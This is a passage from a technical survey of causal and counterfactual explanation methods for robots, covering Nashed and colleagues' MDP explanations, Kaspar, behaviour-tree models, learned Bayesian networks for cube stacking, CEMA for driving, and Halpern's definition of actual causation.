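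*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) models the computation that leads to the policy and to the choice of an action. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) instead models the events of an actual run. It includes noise variables and estimates their likely values from what happened, so it suits questions about how the run might have gone differently.

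Nashed and colleagues first build a causal graph from the relevant part of the decision process, then arrange it in layers. Their 2022 preprint of the same title specifies that each arrow goes only from one layer to the next. They then remove whatever has no bearing on the question, and finally use a recursive algorithm to find the sets of variables that count as causes.

Their own example is a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck, while its passenger wonders why. A simplified version shows how the simplest graph works. Each state combines two factors, whether there is a truck ahead and whether a car is coming the other way, so there are four states. The policy is to drive on if there is no truck, overtake if there is a truck and the other lane is free, and wait if there is a truck and an oncoming car. The factors form the first layer of the graph, the states the second and the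 chosen action the third. A state is true when both factors have the matching values, and the car chooses the action that the policy pairs with the true state.

The passenger asks why the car is waiting rather than overtaking. Without the oncoming car, the policy would choose "overtake", so the oncoming car is a cause. Under the definition that Nashed and colleagues use, the truck is also a cause, because without it the car would no longer be waiting. But removing the truck would make the car drive on rather than overtake, so a program should pick the oncoming car to answer the passenger's question well.

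This graph keeps the policy fixed. It can show that the oncoming car made the difference under this policy, but not why the policy is to wait when the robot could squeeze past. Explaining that requires looking at the other parts of the decision process, so Nashed and colleagues distinguish four types of explanation. The wording in the table is invented.

| What the explanation refers to | Why the car is waiting |
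|---|---|
| State factors | A car is coming the other way |
| Rewards | A collision costs far more than a delay |
| Transition probabilities | The truck will probably move off soon |
| Future states and their values | Waiting leads to a clear road in a few seconds |

Earlier methods mostly handled one type each and relied on rules of thumb. One rated a state factor as important if changing it greatly altered the expected reward. This can pick out the wrong factor. For example, heavy rain might lower the expected reward of every option without changing which one the robot chooses. The method would still rate rain as important.

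Nashed and colleagues compared the causal explanations with explanations from three older methods in a study with 189 people. Participants watched simulated driving scenes and ranked explanations that all used the same sentence template. For each of the three types of explanation that an older method could produce, they preferred the causal version. Causal explanations that referred to state factors or to future values tied for first. The older method for state factors came next, ahead of the causal explanations that referred to rewards or probabilities. Participants' preferences therefore depended on what an explanation referred to as well as on whether causal analysis had produced it. These preferences don't show that participants understood the car better.

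For state factors, the method can find causes exactly in any Markov decision process. For the other types, finding them exactly can be impossible because of the problem's structure, or too slow because the problem is large. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces an algorithm called MeanRESP, which ranks causes by their responsibility for the action and can give an approximate answer when time is short.

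The engineer needs the whole decision process, including its probabilities and rewards, and the robot must have actually used that process. As Nashed and colleagues point out, a neural network that has learned a policy does not represent rewards or probabilities explicitly, so they can't be used to explain it. The model also starts from the robot's estimate of its state. If the car's camera misidentified a bridge as a truck, the model will correctly give "truck ahead" as a cause of the waiting but won't explain why the camera was wrong.

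### Kaspar

The last example is a causal model for the robot Kaspar, which its designers wrote by hand. Kaspar is a humanoid robot that works with autistic children, partly to help them practise seeing things from someone else's viewpoint. In one game, it asks a child to show it a picture of a certain animal. If the child misjudges what Kaspar can see, the robot gives an explanation such as "I cannot see the animal, because you are holding it too high."

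In *Kaspar Causally Explains*, Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues model four such games with ten variables and two equations. In the first equation, Kaspar can see when it is awake, its eyes are uncovered and nothing blocks its view. In the second, it can see the chosen animal when it can see at all, the child has picked the right animal, and the picture is at the right height, distance, rotation and sideways position. They describe this as a single high-level model of hardware, software and environment. The equations treat states of the robot, such as closed eyes, the same way as parts of its surroundings, such as a wall or a badly held picture.

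Several things can be wrong at once. Suppose Kaspar is asleep and the picture is also too far away. Neither waking Kaspar nor moving the picture closer would help alone, because the other problem would remain, so a simple difference-making test finds no single cause. The same is true of Carla, who stood too far from the greeting robot and also faced away from it.

Araujo and colleagues use a definition of cause that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed for such cases, and Nashed and colleagues use a version of it too. It allows the analyst to change other variables before testing the suspected cause. To test the distance, the analyst first supposes that Kaspar is awake. Kaspar still can't see the picture when it is too far away but can see it at the right distance, so the distance counts as a cause. Supposing instead that the picture is at the right distance shows in the same way that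 sleep is a cause. The definition also requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous, so the two together don't count as a third cause. Under this definition, Carla's distance and her gaze are both causes of the missing greeting.

Hearing every cause might overwhelm a child, so Kaspar gives only the one that experts ranked highest. The child can then fix that problem, and if Kaspar still can't see the animal, the program works out the causes again.

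The designers had to supply all the variables, both equations, the ranking and the spoken phrases. A human operator in the room enters the values on a keyboard, so the explanation "you are holding it too high" depends on where the operator judged the picture to be, not on anything Kaspar sensed. This may be enough for teaching a child about viewpoints. An engineer couldn't use it to find out why a camera had missed a picture, because the model has no variable for the camera image or for the program that interprets it. The model also has no variable for lighting, so if every other value were correct, it would give the result that Kaspar can see the animal even in a completely dark room.

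## Adding a model of the environment

The causal model of the delivery robot's behaviour tree starts from a scanner reading and ends with a choice to drive or to ask for room. It can't explain why the trolley was only 40 centimetres away, or what happens in the corridor once the robot moves. To cover these, the engineer has to write rules describing how the surroundings behave and connect them to the tree's variables.

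### Joining the surroundings to the tree

Love and colleagues call these rules a state model. In their memory exercise, the state model describes the simulated user. For instance, the user's attention and confusion affect their engagement, and their response time depends on their reaction speed and the length and complexity of the sequence.

The delivery robot can make do with one rule. If positions are in centimetres from the start of the corridor, then

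gap = trolley's position − robot's position.

The engineer's lists of what each leaf reads and changes connect this rule to the tree. PathClear? reads the gap, which we assume for now the scanner measures exactly, and Drive changes the robot's position. Suppose the trolley is at 200 and the robot is at 130 with a fragile load. The gap is 70, so the path counts as clear, and Drive moves the robot slowly forward to 160. The gap is now 40, so on the next tick PathClear? fails and the robot asks for room.

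The robot's position now affects the gap, the gap affects whether Drive runs, and Drive affects the position. Separate copies of the position keep this from becoming a loop, because the first copy affects whether Drive runs and Drive affects only the second. Love and colleagues' program builds the copies in this order:

1. It creates a first copy of every state variable, for the start of the tick.
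2. It goes through the leaves from left to right. For each one, it draws arrows to the leaf's result, and to its choice if it is an action, from the latest copies of the variables the leaf reads. It also adds whatever affects those variables in the state model.
3. If the leaf is an action, the program adds new copies of the variables it can change, with arrows from whether the leaf ran and what it chose.
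4. At the end, it links successive copies of each variable that has no direct causes in the state model. The robot's position therefore stays the same if Drive does not run. The gap needs no such link, because the two positions fix it.

Each graph covers one tick. The last copies in one tick have the same values as the first copies in the next, so a person can trace a cause back through earlier ticks by asking further questions.

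| Question | Answers from the joined model |
|---|---|
| Why did you ask for room rather than drive? | The gap was 40 cm. At 50 cm or more, I would have driven. |
| Why was the gap 40 cm rather than at least 50? | The trolley was at 200 cm, and 210 would have been far enough. Or: I was at 160 cm, and 150 would have been far enough back. |
| Why were you at 160 cm rather than 130? | I drove forward on the previous tick. |

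The robot's approach caused the narrow gap as much as the trolley did. Neither the tree nor the state model alone could have shown this.

### Missing and wrong arrows

Suppose the engineer had worked out the rule for the gap while the robot was parked at 160, so she wrote "gap = trolley's position − 160" and drew no arrow from the robot's position to the gap. In the case above, her rule still gives the right answer of 40. But when someone asks why the gap was so small, the robot can mention only the trolley. Staff will move trolleys out of its way without questioning why it drives up so close before it asks for room.

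As with a mistake in the lists for the leaves, a reader can't tell from the answer that a cause is missing. Love and colleagues show the same effect in a tree of five nodes, in which an early action changes one variable, that variable affects a second, and the last leaf reads the second. Without the arrow between the two variables, the robot can still explain the last leaf's behaviour by the second variable, but the first variable and the action that changed it no longer appear in any answer.

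They demonstrate this by reasoning through the graph. Their experiments don't show how often it would happen in practice, because they wrote both the simulated user and the model of that user, and the model's arrows match the simulated user's rules. An engineer who models real patients can't be sure that the arrows match how those patients behave.

Unnecessary arrows do less harm in the part of the model where the program can run a leaf's own code than in the other part. If an engineer lists the time of day as an input to PathClear?, the program runs the leaf's code with different times and finds that nothing changes. The mistake only wastes computing time, though this can add up. In the worst case, where every leaf may read and change every state variable, doubling the number of state variables roughly quadruples the number of arrows.

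The state model contains no code to correct her. If she wrongly believes that people clear a corridor when the robot flashes its light, and writes a rule saying so, the robot will explain that the corridor stayed blocked because it did not flash its light. A listener could not tell this false explanation from a true one.

### What the robot took to be there

Suppose low sunlight hits the delivery robot's scanner at an open doorway and produces a false reading of 40 centimetres, so the robot asks for room although nothing is in the way. If its model has a single variable called "distance", the robot will explain that the distance was 40 centimetres and that it would have driven on if the distance had been 50. This describes its program correctly, but a nurse will take it as a statement about the doorway and look for an obstacle.

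Using separate variables for the true distance and the scanner's reading solves this problem. Suppose the nearest object is 300 centimetres away. The reading equals the true distance unless sunlight hits the scanner, in which case the reading is 40 centimetres. PathClear? has an arrow from the reading but none from the true distance.

| Intervention | Reading | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
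| None | 40 cm | Asks for room |
| do(true distance = 500 cm) | 40 cm | Asks for room |
| do(sunlight on scanner = no) | 300 cm | Drives |
| do(reading = 300 cm) | 300 cm | Drives |

The robot can now say, "I took the doorway to be blocked because my scanner read 40 centimetres." An engineer can then ask why the scanner gave that reading and learn about the sunlight. The second row shows why removing an obstacle would have achieved nothing.

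The robot can't detect its error when it makes the decision, because its log records the reading and not the true distance. This affects how it should phrase its answers. Suppose it passes 1,000 doorways, 100 of them blocked, and its scanner gives a short reading at 95 per cent of the blocked doorways and 5 per cent of the clear ones. It will stop at 95 blocked doorways and 45 clear ones. "The doorway was blocked" would be false in 45 of those 140 cases, almost a third, while "I took the doorway to be blocked" would be true in all of them. To say "I was mistaken", the robot needs a second source, such as a later reading, a ceiling camera or the nurse.

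*COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) builds the distinction into a model of a robot that stacks blocks into a tower. For each step, the model has one variable for the true state of the tower, another for the robot's noisy observation of it, and a third for the action. The robot chooses the action from the observation. The tower's next state depends on its true current state, the action and any error in carrying out the action.

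An engineer can use this structure to distinguish a camera error from an arm error when the two look the same from outside. Suppose the camera locates the lower block one centimetre to the left of its true position. The robot centres the next block on the position it observed, and the tower falls. The block would have landed in the centre if the observation had been correct, but it would still have landed a centimetre off if the arm had moved without any error. The engineer should therefore adjust the camera rather than the arm.

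Love and colleagues' method can represent part of the environment. An engineer can add the true distance, the sensor reading and a sunlight variable to the state model, because the rule connecting them is deterministic. The method still can't represent readings that vary at random.

### Learning the model in simulation

The engineer can work out the rule for the gap from geometry, and staff can tell her when the trolleys come out. But few people could state the probability that a plastic cube stays put when it is dropped from five centimetres and lands slightly off-centre. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use a program to learn such probabilities from simulated attempts.

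In their first task, a robot has to place one five-centimetre cube on another. They chose six variables: how far off-centre the upper cube is in each of two directions, the height from which the robot drops it, the colours of the two cubes, and whether the upper cube ends up on top. They simulated 20,000 attempts, randomly choosing the colours, offsets of up to three centimetres either way, and a drop height between 0.4 and 10 centimetres for each.

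From these attempts, the program learned a causal Bayesian network, a causal model in which a variable's direct causes determine the probability of each of its values, rather than the value itself. The program first divided each offset into five intervals and the drop height into seven. It then used statistical tests to find which variables depend on one another, and drew arrows between them. Both offsets and the drop height got arrows to success, and the colours got none. Finally, it recorded in a table the share of successes for each of the 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 combinations of intervals.

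To explain a failure, the robot looks for the nearest situation in which it would probably have succeeded. It uses breadth-first search, starting from the intervals of the failed attempt. It first tries every change of one variable by one interval, then every combination of two such changes, and so on. It stops at the first situation with a predicted success rate above a chosen threshold, which is 80 per cent in the examples.

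In one example, the robot drops the cube from 5 centimetres, 1.5 centimetres to one side of the centre. The network gives this a 58 per cent chance of success. Lowering the drop by one interval, to between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, raises the chance to 91 per cent, so the robot explains that it stacked the cube too high. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that moving the cube one interval towards the centre would also have been enough. The robot cites the height only because of the order in which the search tries the variables.

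The pseudocode printed in the paper mistakenly puts the starting situation back in the queue instead of the new one, so a literal copy would never get beyond single moves. The researchers' own program must have differed, because one of their examples takes several moves, lowering the drop by three intervals and shifting the cube by one.

The second task is to drop a sphere into a plate, a bowl or a glass. The program found that the offsets and the container's size and height affect success, that the container's type matters only through its size and height, and that colour and curvature don't matter. It also found four links among the container's type, size, height and curvature, but could not determine their directions, because the same data often fit either direction. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set those directions by hand, so even this learned model relies partly on expert knowledge.

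They then compared the predictions with real robots, without any retraining.

| | Cube on cube | Sphere into container |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts | 20,000 | 800,000 |
| Real attempts | 180 on each of two robots | 135 on one robot |
| Agreement with the simulation | 71% and 69% | 72% |

The agreement score is based on the difference between predicted and real success rates at the tested points. If it is 100 minus the average difference, as the description suggests, the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Some of that error is due to chance, because each real rate is based on only five attempts. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over five attempts will differ from it by 19 points on average.

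Some of the difference between simulated and real results is not due to chance. Real cubes began to fall off at lower drop heights than simulated ones, and the real plate caught fewer spheres than predicted, perhaps because it was not perfectly flat. In such cases the search may stop at a drop height from which a real cube would still fall off. The 70 and 72 per cent in the paper's summary concern predicted success rates, not the share of explanations that are right. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro give six worked examples of the explanations.

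Their network also leaves out the robot's program. "Too far to the left" explains why the cube fell, but not why the arm let go of it there. An engineer who wanted both explanations would connect the network to a model of the robot's design, with arrows from the program's chosen release point and the error in the arm's movement to the offset. Love and colleagues suggest using causal Bayesian networks to bring chance into their own models, which would make the two kinds of model easier to connect.

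### From explaining failures to preventing them

A robot can also consult the network before it acts. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the robot predicts its chance of success. If the chance is too low, it runs the same search, moves its gripper to the middle of the intervals it finds, and then lets go. This reduced errors by 97 per cent when the robot had to stack a single cube.

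Taller towers are harder because a mistake may not cause a failure until later. A cube placed slightly off-centre can count as a success at first but make the tower fall two cubes later. The network therefore needs separate variables for each placement, just as the delivery robot's graph needs separate copies of its position. In one demonstration on a real robot, the first cube was too far to the right and the third stack failed. When the robot placed the first cube further to the left, all three stayed up.

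The reported success on these towers varies between publications. In the 2022 preprint, the method prevented around 75 per cent of the errors with three cubes. Diehl's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Interpretable Methods for Handling Robot Task Failures* (2025), gives 95 per cent for the version published in 2023. The method or the test may have changed in between, so the preprint does not support the higher figure.

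If the robot moves to the situation the search found and then succeeds, this supports one half of the counterfactual explanation, the claim that it would have succeeded there. It doesn't show that the explanation identified what was wrong with the original attempt, because a robot that always centred its cubes and released them low would also prevent most failures without diagnosing any of them.

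The amount to learn rises steeply with the number of direct causes. If each cause is divided into five intervals, two causes give 25 combinations to estimate and four give 625. Diehl reduces the learning needed by starting a new task from an old network. A robot that had learned to stack one cube, but had no data on stacking two, failed half as often when it started from the one-cube probabilities as when it started from even odds. For a model of people's impressions of a navigating robot, Diehl had too little data to learn the arrows, so he drew them by hand and learned only the probabilities.

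### A physics simulator inside the model

Cannizzaro and colleagues object that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's network ignores errors in sensors and motors and needs retraining for each new task. Their own model runs a physics simulator inside a probabilistic program, an ordinary program that makes random draws at marked points, instead of using a table of learned probabilities. A model for a self-driving car can use a driving simulator in the same way.

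The engineer specifies each block's size, mass and position, and the typical size of the camera's and arm's errors. For each possible placement, the program samples true block positions that fit the camera image, adds a random placement error, and simulates what happens to the tower. The share of simulated towers that stay up is the estimated chance of success. For a heavier block, the engineer only changes the mass, whereas Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro would have to simulate thousands of new attempts and relearn their model.

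In simulated experiments, the model was right 88.6 per cent of the time about whether a tower would stand, and a robot that used it to choose placements completed 94.2 per cent of its tasks. The researchers also demonstrated the model on a real household robot. They recommend setting a stricter threshold where the sensors are poor or where a falling block could hit someone, because wrongly trusting a tower may do far more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

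The physics simulator is still a model that someone else wrote. If simulated cubes bounce less than real ones, the program's predictions will be too optimistic, as the learned network's were. Running simulations during the task also takes longer than looking up values in a table.

### Hidden common causes

Choosing offsets and colours at random, as Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did, helps a program avoid mistaking a correlation for a cause. Suppose a program instead learned the delivery robot's environment from logs in which the robot gets stuck more often when the fire doors are open. At mealtimes, staff prop the doors open and also bring out the trolleys. If the logs don't record mealtimes, the program may draw an arrow from open doors to getting stuck. The robot will then explain that it would have got through if the doors had been shut, which is false because the trolleys would still have been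 in its way.

Choosing the offsets at random prevents this, as it would if the steward placed visitors in front of the greeting robot at random. If cubes with large offsets fall more often in the simulation, the offset must be responsible.

The sphere task is a partial exception. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro scaled the whole container by a random factor instead of setting its size and height separately. This factor is not one of the network's eight variables, so it is a hidden common cause of size and height. Every simulated glass had the same proportions, and the data contain no squat glass or tall plate. An explanation that changes only the height may therefore describe a container that nobody simulated. In one of their examples, the search changes both size and height, giving a wider, lower container, which they sensibly read as advice to use a bowl instead of a cup.

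Random choices in a simulator also rule out only the hidden causes that could occur in the simulator. On a real arm, a worn joint might both shift the cube sideways and tilt it. The network has a variable for the shift but none for the tilt, so the robot would recommend a smaller offset, and the cube might still fall because of the tilt.

Cannizzaro and colleagues' model has a similar gap. It assumes that the camera's errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. A badly calibrated camera errs in the same direction every time, so its calibration is a hidden common cause of all the errors. The model would treat a long run of errors to the left as chance. An engineer could fix this by adding a variable for the calibration, with an arrow to every observation, but only if she already suspected the camera.

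### Chance

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's robot says that it dropped the cube from too high because the chance of success was 58 per cent from that height and 91 per cent from a lower one. Both figures are rates over many similar drops, so we can use them to answer Pearl's question about doing, but not to determine whether the height made this particular cube fall. The cube may have fallen because the gripper twisted as it opened, in which case it might have fallen from the lower height too.

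To answer a question about the particular cube, the engineer has to keep the random errors of that attempt the same and change only the height. This is easy in a simulation. Love and colleagues added random variation to their simulated user's accuracy and response time, but generated it from a fixed starting number, so every rerun of a case has the same variation. For a real drop, the engineer has to estimate the likely errors from the log, and her model needs variables for them.

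Cannizzaro and colleagues' model has such variables for the errors of both the camera and the arm. So far they have used it to predict outcomes and choose actions. They say it could be extended to answer counterfactual questions, but leave that to future work.

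## Finding the counterfactual that answers the question

An engineer with a log and a causal model can check any particular "what if" about a robot's action. But a nurse who asks why the robot stopped has no "what if" in mind, so a program has to find one for her. There may be thousands of candidates, and most either leave the action unchanged or answer some other question.

### Testing one change

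Checking a counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Fix the circumstances. From the log, work out the value that every variable had at that moment, including any random errors.
2. Intervene. Set the chosen variable to its new value.
3. Recompute. Update everything that depends on that variable and keep the rest as it was.

When an ordinary program made the decision, the first step mostly means reading the log. The step is harder when chance is involved, and skipping it can reverse the answer. Suppose a robot arm tries to put a five-centimetre cube on another one, aiming 1 centimetre to the right of centre. The cube lands 4 centimetres to the right and falls, because it can't stay on if it lands more than 2.5 centimetres off centre. The gripper must have slipped by 3 centimetres. If the robot had aimed at the centre, the same slip would have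 put the cube 3 centimetres off centre, and it would still have fallen. Someone who ignored the log and assumed the average slip, which is zero, would wrongly conclude that better aim would have kept the cube from falling.

### Searching for the change

Love and colleagues automate the choice of what to change. Given a fact and a foil, their program for behaviour trees works as follows:

1. It restores the recorded values for the moment in question.
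2. It drops every variable that is not a direct or indirect cause of the one in the question.
3. It sets one remaining variable at a time to each of its other possible values, recomputes, and keeps every change that produces the foil. It divides continuous variables, such as distance, into steps.
4. If no single change works, it tries all pairs of changes, then all sets of three, up to a chosen limit. It stops at the first size that produces the foil and returns every answer of that size.

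Suppose an engineer asks why the delivery robot's condition PathClear? returned Failure rather than Success on a scanner reading of 40 centimetres. The search keeps four causes: the reading, and whether each of Fallback, Sequence and PathClear? ran. If any of those nodes had not run, PathClear? would have returned Invalid instead of the foil, Success. A reading of 50 centimetres or more would have produced Success, so the reading is the only answer. The stacking robot's search for the nearest likely success, described in the previous section, also tries small numbers of changes first.

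Many questions have several answers of the same size. In the model that includes the corridor, "Why did you not drive?" has four: PathClear? failed, the gap was too small, the trolley was too close, and the robot had come too far forward. All four are true, but the first helps only an engineer, and the search doesn't choose between them. Love and colleagues had the program pick among such answers at random in their experiment with the greeting robot.

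### Why joint changes are expensive

The number of combinations to test at each size is

C(N, D) × R^D,

where N is the number of variables in the search, D is how many of them change together, R is the number of alternative values each can take, and C(N, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables from N. The table assumes ten alternative values for each variable and a thousandth of a second per test, both invented. The last column uses the size of Love and colleagues' model of the memory exercise.

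| Variables changed together | 12 variables to search | 177 variables to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 tests, 0.1 seconds | 1,770 tests, 2 seconds |
| 2 | 6,600 tests, 7 seconds | 1.6 million tests, 26 minutes |
| 3 | 220,000 tests, 4 minutes | 909 million tests, 10.5 days |

Dropping variables that are not causes and stopping early therefore both save a great deal of time. The table shows close to the worst case, since many variables in a behaviour tree have only two possible values. Love and colleagues found in their own tests that the search was fast enough to answer in real time.

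### The greeting robot, worked through

The greeting robot shows how the foil determines the answer. All the numbers here are invented, and so is the engagement formula, which differs from the one used earlier:

engagement = 0.5 × gaze + 0.5 × (1 − distance/5).

A person's score is still engagement times detection confidence, and the threshold is now 0.5.

| | Distance | Gaze | Confidence | Engagement | Score |
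|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 2 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Beth | 1 m | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The robot greets Amir. The next table lists the values that a single sensed input would have to reach, with the others held fixed, to produce each foil.

| Input changed alone | Foil: no one in particular | Foil: Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Amir's distance | Beyond about 3.4 m | None |
| Amir's gaze | Below about 0.51 | None |
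| Amir's confidence | Below about 0.71 | None |
| Beth's distance | None | None |
| Beth's gaze | None | Above 0.775 |
| Beth's confidence | None | None |

The question "Why Amir rather than no one in particular?" has three answers, and the one based on his distance is probably the easiest to explain to him. If he were 3.5 metres away, his score would be 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.15) = 0.495, just under the threshold.

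The robot greeted Amir rather than Beth because Beth was not looking at it directly enough. No other single input explains the choice. Changing Amir alone would not get Beth a greeting, because even if he left the hall, her score of 0.44 would be below the threshold. If she walked right up to the robot, her score would rise only to 0.52, and if instead the camera detected her with full confidence, it would rise only to 0.55. Both are below Amir's 0.63.

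Engagement is also a variable in the model, so the search would return the counterfactual that the robot would have greeted Beth if her engagement had been above about 0.79. This is true but of little use to her, because she can change her engagement only through her gaze and distance.

The search also misses some true counterfactuals. If Amir had stood 4 metres away and the camera had been fully confident about Beth, he would have scored 0.45 and she 0.55, so the robot would have greeted her. The search doesn't report this pair of changes because it stops once it finds the counterfactual about Beth's gaze. If the robot could detect that she was blind, a pair that didn't change her gaze might be the more useful answer.

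### What makes a counterfactual a good answer

Love and colleagues judge their explanations against several properties from earlier research. One is validity, which means that the change produces the foil. Their counterfactuals are valid, at least within the model, because the program tests each one before reporting it.

A counterfactual is minimal if it changes as few things as possible. One search method counts how many variables change but ignores how far each one moves, so moving a trolley 10 centimetres and moving it 10 kilometres each count as one change. Researchers disagree about how to measure closeness to the actual case, and different measures can favour different counterfactuals.

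Plausibility means the imagined situation could reasonably occur. "I would have greeted no one if Amir had stood 40 metres away" is valid and minimal, but useless in a hall 20 metres long. The causal model ensures only that the consequences of a change make sense. Love and colleagues don't check whether the change itself is plausible, though they suggest a program could favour more likely situations.

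Discriminative power is how reliably changing the named variable changes the decision. Amir's distance would lack this power if the robot would still have greeted him at most other distances. A strict version requires every other value to change the decision. Amir's distance fails this test because moving one centimetre would make no difference. The greeting robot's program uses a weaker version, looking for a threshold beyond which every value it tests changes the decision. Its explanations can therefore take the form "because Amir was less than 3.4 metres away".

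The strict version of a counterfactual explanation must name facts about the case whose change would guarantee a different decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that, for programs that sort cases into classes, no method can always give such an explanation. In the paper's example, a program decides where to take a friend. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would pick the beach on a hot day but still the cinema on a mild one, so changing the weather does not guarantee a different decision. Neither does changing the friend's hobby, or changing both at once. According to the paper's classification, nearly all existing methods instead give one change that works. A listener should therefore not take "it would have picked the beach if it had been hot" to mean that any other weather would have changed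 the decision.

### Search by simulation

A self-driving car in traffic is harder to model as a fixed graph, because the vehicles that matter change from moment to moment. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a program called CEMA that does without a graph. It needs only a simulator that can generate possible futures from a given moment. To explain why a car changed lanes, it does the following:

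1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 futures from there. The other vehicles follow different routes in different futures, and the car changes lanes in some of them but not in others.
3. It ranks possible causes by how strongly they go with the lane change across those futures.

In a made-up example, the vehicle ahead slows down in 60 of the 100 futures. The car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40, so the slowing would rank high. A van on the far side of the junction turns left about equally often whether or not the car changes lanes, so its turn would rank near zero.

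CEMA describes each vehicle by many yes-or-no features, such as whether it slows down, stops or is slower than the car. It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each feature by how well it predicts the lane change. To find the car's purpose, CEMA compares travel time, collisions and other outcomes between futures with and without the lane change. The method follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas that people choose causes in a similar way, by imagining alternatives close to what happened.

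Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes, for which experts had already explained the car's behaviour.

| What the car did | The experts' explanation |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | The vehicle ahead was slowing down to turn right |
| Joined a road early | A vehicle had stopped to give way before turning left |
| Entered a roundabout without waiting | A vehicle was moving over to leave at the next exit |
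| Merged into a queue early | A vehicle had stopped to leave a gap |

Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA's main causes agreed with the experts' in all four scenes. They give no percentage of correct answers, and four scenes would be too few for a meaningful one. The expert explanations came from the team that built the car's planning program. Two of CEMA's authors were on that team, so the comparison was not fully independent. They also asked people to rate the explanations, but ratings can't show whether the causes are right.

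The researchers then increased the number of vehicles in the first scene to 20, which gave CEMA 180 features to consider, most of them irrelevant. It still ranked the same causes highest. It also found these causes when it used far fewer than 100 futures, and when the researchers made its predictions of other drivers much less certain.

Ranking by correlation has a weakness that these tests don't address. In the first scene, one of CEMA's answers was that the other vehicle "will be slower than us". That feature depends on the car's own speed, so it can become true because the car changes lanes and speeds up. The feature would then correlate with the lane change partly because the lane change produced it. Related features are also hard to separate. A driver who means to turn right slows down first, so turning and slowing occur together in most futures, and the regression may divide the importance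 between them in a way that has no causal meaning. An intervention that made the vehicle slow down without turning would separate them.

### When something else would have done the same

Love and colleagues' search begins with what lawyers call the but-for test, under which the trolley is a cause because the robot would have driven on without it. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses two standard kinds of case in which this test finds no cause.

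In one kind of case, several causes are each sufficient, as with the firing squad. For the delivery robot, this happens when a nurse presses the stop button at the moment the scanner detects a trolley. Either alone would have stopped the robot. The search handles this well. It finds no single change that would have kept the robot moving, so it tries pairs and reports that the robot would have driven on if there had been no button press and no trolley.

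In the other kind, which philosophers call preemption, a backup would have acted but didn't need to. Suppose the delivery robot also has a safety circuit that cuts power to the motors if the wheels are still turning 20 centimetres from an obstacle. The program stops the robot 40 centimetres from the trolley, so the circuit never fires. The robot clearly didn't hit the trolley because the program stopped it. But if the program hadn't stopped it, the circuit would have, so the program fails the but-for test.

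Here the search gives a misleading answer. It finds that the robot would have hit the trolley if the program had failed and the circuit had been disconnected, so it lists the program and the circuit equally as reasons, although the circuit did nothing. The fallback nodes in behaviour trees contain many backups like this.

### Actual causes

Halpern's remedy is to hold some of what really happened fixed during the test. On his 2015 definition, a variable's value (or a set of values) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

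1. Both the cause and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at the values they actually had and changing the cause would remove the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

The second condition separates the program from the circuit.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Result |
|---|---|---|
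| The program fails to stop the robot | Nothing | The circuit fires and the robot stops |
| The program fails to stop the robot | The circuit did not fire | The robot hits the trolley |
| The circuit is disconnected | Anything | The program stops the robot |

The program is an actual cause, as the second row shows. The circuit is not, whatever we hold fixed, because the program stopped the robot and would have done so without the circuit. Halpern's example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

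Earlier versions of the definition also let the analyst set other variables to values they did not actually have, as in the Kaspar example. Under those versions, the stop button and the trolley are each a cause, but under the 2015 version they are two parts of one cause, which matches the search result.

The freedom in the earlier versions also allows odd causes. Suppose a robot has a soft bumper but never touches anyone. Under the earlier versions, the bumper is a cause of nobody being hurt, because it would have mattered in a collision. The 2015 version doesn't count the bumper as a cause by itself, but it still counts the bumper and the absence of a collision together as one.

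To apply the 2015 definition, a search like Love and colleagues' would also need to hold some variables at their actual values. It currently changes variables only to values they did not have, so it cannot hold "the circuit did not fire" in place. Adding this step makes the search much slower, because a program may have to consider every set of variables it could hold fixed, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets.

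The model also needs a variable for whether the circuit fired. If it has variables only for the program, the circuit and the outcome, it can't distinguish this case from one with two sufficient causes. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that any causal claim holds only relative to a model, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), which Halpern co-wrote, examines how the choice of variables affects the verdict. Engineers who want such explanations therefore have to log the backups that stayed idle as well as whatever acted.

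A more exact question can sometimes avoid the problem. If we ask why the robot stopped 40 centimetres from the trolley rather than 20, the program is an ordinary but-for cause. That answer would satisfy an engineer, but a visitor who wants to know why nobody got hurt may not care about the extra 20 centimetres.

Even the 2015 definition gives some results that most people would reject. Suppose the robot signals that it will give way, a porter pushes a trolley across only because of the signal, and the robot waits. If we hold the trolley's crossing fixed and remove the robot's decision to give way, the two collide. The definition therefore counts that decision as a cause of there being no collision, although the trolley would not have crossed without it. A robot could use this reasoning to take credit for preventing accidents that its own signals had made possible. Halpern discusses a case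 with the same structure, in which a poisoner acts only because a bodyguard has already supplied the antidote. He concedes that no version of the definition handles it without a further judgement about which situations are normal.

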